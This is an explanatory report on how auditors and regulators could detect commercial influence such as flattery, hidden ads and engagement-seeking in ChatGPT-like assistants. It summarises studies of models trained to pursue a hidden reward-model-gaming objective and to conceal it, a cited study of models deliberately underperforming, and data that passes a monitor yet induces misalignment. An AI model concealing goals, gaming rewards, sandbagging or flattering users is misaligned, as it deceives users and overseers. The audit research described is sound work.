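Test accounts show what an assistant does, but not how it affects people. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) looks for such effects in 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025.

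They used a neural network to find recurring themes in the posts and a language model to label which posts contained each theme. They then fitted a line to the share of posts on each theme and allowed its slope to change only on the dates of twelve major releases:

λ(t) = β₀ + Σⱼ γⱼ · max(0, t − τⱼ)

Here λ(t) is the share of posts on day t, τⱼ is the date of release j, and γⱼ is the change in slope from that date. A change counted as stable if it appeared in at least half of 100 random resamples of the posts.

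Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise when GPT-4o was released on 13 May 2024. They came mostly from different people, and only 364 posts were about both, out of 2,253 on therapy and 2,926 on attachment. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints that week involved emotional engagement, although an OpenAI study had found that only about 2% of messages were about companionship or social or emotional issues.

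The timing fits the reporting that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on its users' preferences, but it is weak evidence that this training caused the attachment. OpenAI had introduced memory in April 2024 and a new voice mode in July, and the method could place a change only at a release date. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the public, and what they choose to post about may change even when their use does not.

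The forum might still have served as an early warning. Dai and colleagues ran a monitoring method over the posts in date order, and it raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew the flattering update. This result partly depends on hindsight, because the researchers chose the theme after they knew it had become important. The monitor never raised an alert when it used the themes the network had learned by March 2023.

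Donated chat logs are closer to ordinary use, since they contain both the user's messages and the assistant's answers. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of donated ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that also found emotional engagement growing over time. But people who donate their chats may differ from those who don't, and they may leave out the most private ones. The logs also can't show whether the assistant became warmer or its users began confiding in it more, unless someone sends the same messages to an older version.

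### Detecting ads inside answers

A classifier can search for hidden ads without a second version to compare. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on a public set of 44,727 answers from AI search engines, including Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Language models had inserted ads into 13,996 of the answers.

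The team then imitated advertisers trying to avoid detection. They had older and newer models write ads that were either overt or covert and appealed to either emotion or reason. Covert, rational ads by newer models were generally the hardest to find:

| Classifier | Share of original ads found | Share of covert, rational ads by newer models found |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each token | 99.8% | 98.9% |
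| BERT, labelling each token | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, using word lists | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best classifier did almost as well on the new ads, but the random forest, which is light enough to run on a phone, missed more than half of them. Locating an ad exactly was also harder than detecting that one was present, so an ad blocker built on these models would sometimes remove too much text or too little.

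False alarms make up a larger share of flagged answers when ads are rare. ModernBERT wrongly flagged roughly ten of the 4,316 ad-free answers in the test, or 0.2%. If only 1% of real answers contained an ad, about a fifth of the answers it flagged would be false alarms. An auditor who found a few suspicious answers would therefore need to check them by hand.

These tests all used ads inserted into finished answers. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a method that promotes a sponsor while the model is writing, by changing the probabilities of its next tokens. The ad then shapes the answer as it develops, and there may be no original sentence beside it to make it stand out. Heineking and colleagues plan to test their classifiers on ads of this kind. Even if the classifiers succeed, they would not detect an assistant that flatters its users or prolongs their conversations, because they look for promotional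 text.

### Personalisation, updates and terms of service

Two people can get different answers to the same question because ChatGPT remembers different things about them. Auditors can remove this variation by using accounts with no history, but they then miss any effect that develops over months of use. How ads are personalised may also vary. OpenAI said that past chats could influence which ads people saw in its US test, whereas *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that ads were based on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. Policies may have differed by date or region, so auditors have to record both, along with the account's settings.

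The product can also change during a test. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026 and began to allow some ads for health and finance. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) found that the share of responses with ads rose significantly within about two weeks of data. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing both groups at the same time.

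Outside tests also need many accounts, because a company may be running its own A/B test. If it gives half its users a new version, two accounts have a 50% chance of getting different versions. An auditor with one account per group could mistake that difference for an effect of the user's income or plan. With dozens of accounts in each group, the mix of versions would be more similar across groups.

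Terms of service often forbid automated use, and a company can close accounts it catches doing this. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that most audits of real platforms work from the outside because of legal limits and a lack of cooperation. Researchers may therefore struggle to build representative samples. They could ask volunteers to run prompts on their own accounts, but this is slower and exposes the volunteers' private information.

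### When every version has the same influence

Even a perfect outside test can measure only differences. Let b be the rate of some behaviour without commercial influence, c the increase that such influence has caused in every available version, and d₁ and d₂ whatever is specific to versions 1 and 2. Comparing the two versions gives

(b + c + d₁) − (b + c + d₂) = d₁ − d₂

Comparing an assistant's answers across plans, countries and the API cannot reveal an influence that affects them all equally. If years of selecting for return visits had raised the share of answers ending with a question from 20% to 30% everywhere, even a test with a million conversations would show only that the rate was now 30%. Another company's assistant is a poor substitute for a version developed without this selection, because it differs in many other ways and its developers may have selected for return visits too.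 Benchmarks such as DarkBench can show that one model has a higher rate than another, but not what either rate would have been without commercial pressure.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that without access to training data or fine-tuning, users cannot audit whether a company has subtly tilted its assistant's answers towards a product. This is a little too pessimistic, since comparing answers to prompts that differ only in brand name can sometimes reveal a tilt, though not its cause.

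Outside tests can check promises about an assistant's answers more easily than promises about how staff make decisions. If ChatGPT recommended an advertiser more often on accounts with ads turned on than on otherwise identical accounts with ads off, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers, whatever the mechanism. OpenAI also promises not to optimise for time spent, but longer conversations after an update would not show that staff had broken that promise, because the new version might be useful for longer tasks.

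## What access to company records can detect

An inside audit examines a company's training data, reward models, weights or experiment records. Its main advantage over an outside test is that the auditor can see which versions of the assistant the company rejected, and can sometimes build the version that would have existed without a commercial signal.

### Following the records through the pipeline

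Commercial influence can enter at any stage, so an auditor would want records from all of them:

| Record | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator guidelines | Whether the company asked for accurate, helpful or engaging answers | How annotators applied the guidelines |
| Data filters | Which conversations the company discarded | What later stages did with the rest |
| Preference data | Which traits win comparisons | Why people chose as they did |
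| Reward weights | How much each signal counted | How strongly each signal favours a trait |
| A/B dashboards | How candidates differed in return visits or revenue | Which number decided the matter |
| Release decisions | Who chose, for what reasons and over which objections | Reasons nobody wrote down |
| System prompts | What the company added after training, and when | Habits the model already had |

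Annotation guidelines can be very direct evidence. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had annotators rank character chatbots' responses by "engaging-ness", and changed the other questions as new problems appeared, so an auditor would need every dated version. The auditor would also need to know who made each judgement, because some annotators rated existing conversations while others chatted with a character themselves and rated its replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt. If they are right, the second group's judgements would deserve a closer look.

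An auditor can check a filter by measuring how common a trait is in the data before and after filtering. In the earlier example of filtering for continued conversations, closing questions rose from 30% to 39% of responses in one step, which the auditor could see without training a model. This check requires the unfiltered data. Meta's team, for example, screened its comparisons for differences in length and emoji count, so someone who saw only the remaining pairs might wrongly conclude that annotators didn't care about emoji.

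Dated copies of system prompts could settle some disputes quickly. The researcher who attributed ChatGPT's teasers to a system prompt had to infer this from when the teasers appeared, but an auditor could read the prompt.

### What the preference data rewards

The simplest test of preference data is to count how often an answer with a given trait wins when the other answer lacks it. Suppose exactly one answer flatters the user in 2,000 of a company's 10,000 comparisons. If people chose the flattering answer in 1,240 of those 2,000, it won 62% of the time, and chance alone would rarely move the figure more than about two points from 50%.

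Averages over the whole dataset would make this preference look much weaker. Flattery would be only 4.8 percentage points more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones, because most pairs don't differ in flattery. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compares chosen and rejected answers this way and finds few differences. Chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and refusals were about equally common in both.

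An auditor can count only the traits that come to mind. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in My Human Feedback?*, describe a method for discovering others:

1. Convert both answers in each pair to embeddings and subtract one from the other. Train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small network that describes each difference using a few features from a longer list, here about four out of 32.
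2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it to describe the difference. Test the description on 300 other pairs, and discard it if it doesn't predict where the feature appears.
3. Estimate how each remaining feature affects people's choices, while holding length constant.

The third step uses logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

where z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the fitted β measures the feature's effect. (This β has nothing to do with the drift penalty in reinforcement learning.) The team applied the method to seven public datasets. Some of the results bear on commercial influence:

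| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LM Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

An auditor worried about flattery would want to investigate the preference for optimistic answers. But public datasets are a poor guide to what a company's own data rewards, because they disagree. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked them.

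The features only correlate with people's choices. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and they seem to have marked down sustainability because it had nothing to do with the questions. The features also achieved only about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, and the team left out questions with objectively correct answers. No method can find a preference for a trait that never varies within a pair, such as flattery when both answers always flatter the user.

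*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead uses language models to compress the comparisons into readable principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

### Testing the reward model

With access to the reward model, an auditor can measure its taste for a trait directly. The auditor takes several hundred answers, writes a second version of each that differs only in the trait, scores both versions and averages the gap:

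bias = average of [ r(x, answer with the trait) − r(x, answer without it) ]

Adding a compliment also makes an answer longer, so a third version should contain a neutral sentence of the same length. If the compliment raises the score by 0.5 and the neutral sentence raises it by 0.2, the compliment adds 0.3 beyond the effect of length.

When several reward models contribute to the total, the auditor can test each one separately and multiply its bias by its weight to find its contribution. In the earlier flattery example, with a weight of 0.5 on the user signal, the annotators' model contributed −0.1 and the users' model +0.6, so the user signal caused the flattery. The auditor could not have learned this from any number of conversations with the finished assistant. The auditor also needs the drift penalty, because the same bias changes the assistant less when the penalty is larger.

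Sparse autoencoders can help find traits that nobody thought to test. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies them to a seven-billion-parameter reward model and looks for the features that most raise or lower its score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such features into the reward model from the start. If the company kept only the finished assistant, an auditor could try the method in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, which uses the assistant's internal activity to estimate the feedback patterns it learned in training. The paper checks these estimates against the true feedback, which that auditor might not have.

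### Retraining without one signal

A biased reward model is good evidence of pressure towards a trait, but retraining can show how much that pressure changed the assistant. The company trains the assistant again with the same data and settings but without one signal, then compares the two versions. It should repeat both runs several times, because identical training can produce slightly different models. Suppose three models trained with a signal based on users' return visits end 34%, 35% and 36% of their answers with a question, and three trained without it end 29%, 30% and 31% of theirs with one. The signal then adds about five percentage points.

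Movva and colleagues ran a similar, small experiment. In the LM Arena data, when one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied, voters usually chose the unsafe answer. The team swapped the labels on the 1,000 examples where this contrast was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did not noticeably suffer. Those labels had therefore caused much of the problem. The team tested only the reward model, whereas Meta trained whole assistants and tested them on users when it compared three weights on hearts.

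Removing one signal at a time can mislead when signals interact. OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments to training independently and then combines them in one model, as it did for the flattering update of April 2025. With invented figures, an interaction might look like this:

| Changes included | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Thumbs-up data only | 22% |
| New memory only | 23% |
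| Both | 40% |

Adding the thumbs-up data alone raises flattery by 2 points, but removing it from the full version lowers flattery by 17. Both figures are correct, but an auditor who had only one would badly misjudge how much the data matters.

Influence methods, an alternative to retraining, estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that they can only trace a behaviour that is already known, so they can't screen data before training. An auditor who already knows that an assistant asks too many questions could use these methods to look for the training examples that contributed to it.

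### Replaying a release decision

Retraining will not reveal an influence that entered when staff chose between finished models. For that, an auditor can take the test results and ask which version would have won without the commercial metric. Suppose a company had three finalists:

| Finalist | Helpfulness score | Change in daily returns | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | +0.1% | 19% |
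| B | 72 | +0.2% | 21% |
| C | 70 | +0.9% | 33% |

If the company released C but would have released B based on helpfulness alone, its use of return visits added 12 points of flattery. The auditor would need messages or interviews to check that the company would otherwise have chosen based on helpfulness.

With records of many candidates, an auditor could also estimate the correlation between a trait and the return rate, though the estimate would be rough even with 40 candidates. A measured correlation of 0.4 would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.6.

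### Can auditors find a planted objective?

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective that a model had been trained to pursue. The researchers first trained the model on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

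Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, probing conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. This is encouraging for audits with inside access, but one team's failure is weak evidence about what outsiders can do. The training data also contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting, whereas a company's data is unlikely to contain documents explaining that its assistant should bring users back.

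*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or steering conversations towards an emotional bond. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
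|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |

None of these tools requires access to the model's weights, though ChatGPT's ordinary users can't use the last three. Tools that examine the model's internal activity did worse than the best of these. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confessing. This was partly because agents often failed to use good evidence. For example, they read accurate summaries of a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and mistook this for sycophancy.

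The agents' success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Across all the tools, they succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Commercial assistants also learn from example conversations, but a company has little reason to train one to deny that it flatters people.

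The agents reliably found flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding through ordinary chat, because these behaviours appeared in the models' ordinary answers. Auditors may therefore not need inside access to notice the behaviours most relevant to commercial influence. They need it mainly to find the cause, a task AuditBench does not test. Inside access matters more when a model conceals its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which auditors with only outside access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

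### Why a diffuse tendency is harder to find

Auditors in these experiments know that there is something to find, and it can usually be described in one sentence. Commercial pressure might instead produce slightly more flattery, slightly longer answers and a few more closing questions, each through a different decision. No document would describe the overall pattern, and possibly no employee would know about it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they planted each behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which leaves readable traces inside a model. They add that behaviour with more diffuse origins may be harder to audit. Anthropic lists a similar limitation for a 2026 audit of a model with a hidden goal of sabotage, because the sabotage was overt.

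Reading the training data may not solve this problem. A conversation that ends in a question is harmless by itself, and filtering changes only how many such conversations there are. Data that looks innocent can also produce more serious traits. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data could pass a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. They created that data to test the monitor, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident, and it did not concern engagement. But passing a content filter doesn't prove that the data had no effect.

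An auditor can look for a diffuse tendency by testing many traits together. Suppose the auditor predicts that a return-visit signal will increase 20 traits, and each rises by half a standard error, far too little to detect by itself. If the measurement errors are independent and each trait is measured in units of its standard error, the total rises by 20 × 0.5 = 10, with a standard error of √20, or about 4.5. The total is therefore about 2.2 standard errors above zero, which would be unlikely by chance. The auditor must choose the traits and directions in advance and compare the assistant with a version trained without the signal, which probably only the company can provide.

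### Who can demand the records

In the United States, the FTC can demand information without suing anyone, under a power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. It used this power in September 2025 for an inquiry into companion chatbots, asking companies how they make money from engagement, process users' messages, generate responses and approve characters. It does not seem to have published any findings yet.

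On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also plans to make executives testify, according to Curi's source. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Neither report mentions reward models or release metrics. The FTC could probably ask for records on these if it suspected that a company had broken a public promise, such as OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent, because a false promise can be a deceptive practice.

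Lawsuits are another route to company records, because before an American trial each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five private cases against the company, as well as separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general announced on the day of the FTC's demands. The states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

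The states have not yet proved their claim, but it gives them good grounds to request reward weights, A/B results and messages about release decisions, all of which are relevant to whether OpenAI engineered the trait. But discovery can take years, and courts often keep commercially sensitive documents confidential. If the parties settle, the public may never see most of what the states obtain.

ChatGPT now falls partly under the strictest tier of the European Union's Digital Services Act. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that it had designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, it was the first AI chatbot to be designated, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

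The Act requires companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks in the EU, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. The Commission can also ask a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. These powers could give access to release tests that outsiders have never seen.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the new duties under the EU's Digital Services Act apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million users are only some of ChatGPT's total. A conversation about loneliness that involves no web search may fall outside these duties, even though the same model writes the answers. It is also unclear whether researchers could obtain the reward weights used to train that model. The designation does not extend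 the Act's ban on dark patterns to ChatGPT, because that ban applies to online platforms and not to search engines.

### Companies' objections

Privacy is the most serious objection to handing over chat logs, since people tell assistants about their health, legal problems and relationships. Removing names helps, but people can still reveal who they are in what they write. In November 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, despite the company's privacy objections.

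An audit of commercial influence could begin with reward weights, test results and release memos, which contain few or no conversations. If the auditor needs conversation logs, the company can run the auditor's code on its own computers and release only the totals. This protects users' privacy, but the auditor then has to verify that the company ran the code on the complete data.

Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets such as filters and reward weights, but confidentiality agreements and court orders can limit who sees them. If a researcher's request would expose trade secrets, the Digital Services Act lets the company ask for changes, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. Meta's published papers suggest that companies could show an auditor such details about older models without much damage.

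Cost is a stronger objection to retraining than to reading documents. Repeating all of a leading model's training to remove one signal would be extremely expensive. But a company can start from the same pretrained model and repeat only the later stages, or run the comparison on a smaller model, although a smaller model may respond differently. The company may also have done some of this work already, since OpenAI and Meta have both tested individual changes to training. An auditor could start with any existing results and request new training runs only for important questions that remain open.

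Audits could also make staff more careful about what they write down. The employees who discussed OpenAI's flattering update on Slack might have been less open if they had expected a regulator to read their messages. Audits would depend less on candid messages if companies had to keep a short record of every release, listing the final candidates, their test results, any objections and the reason for the choice. Staff could still give a respectable reason for a commercial decision, but the auditor could check it against the test results.
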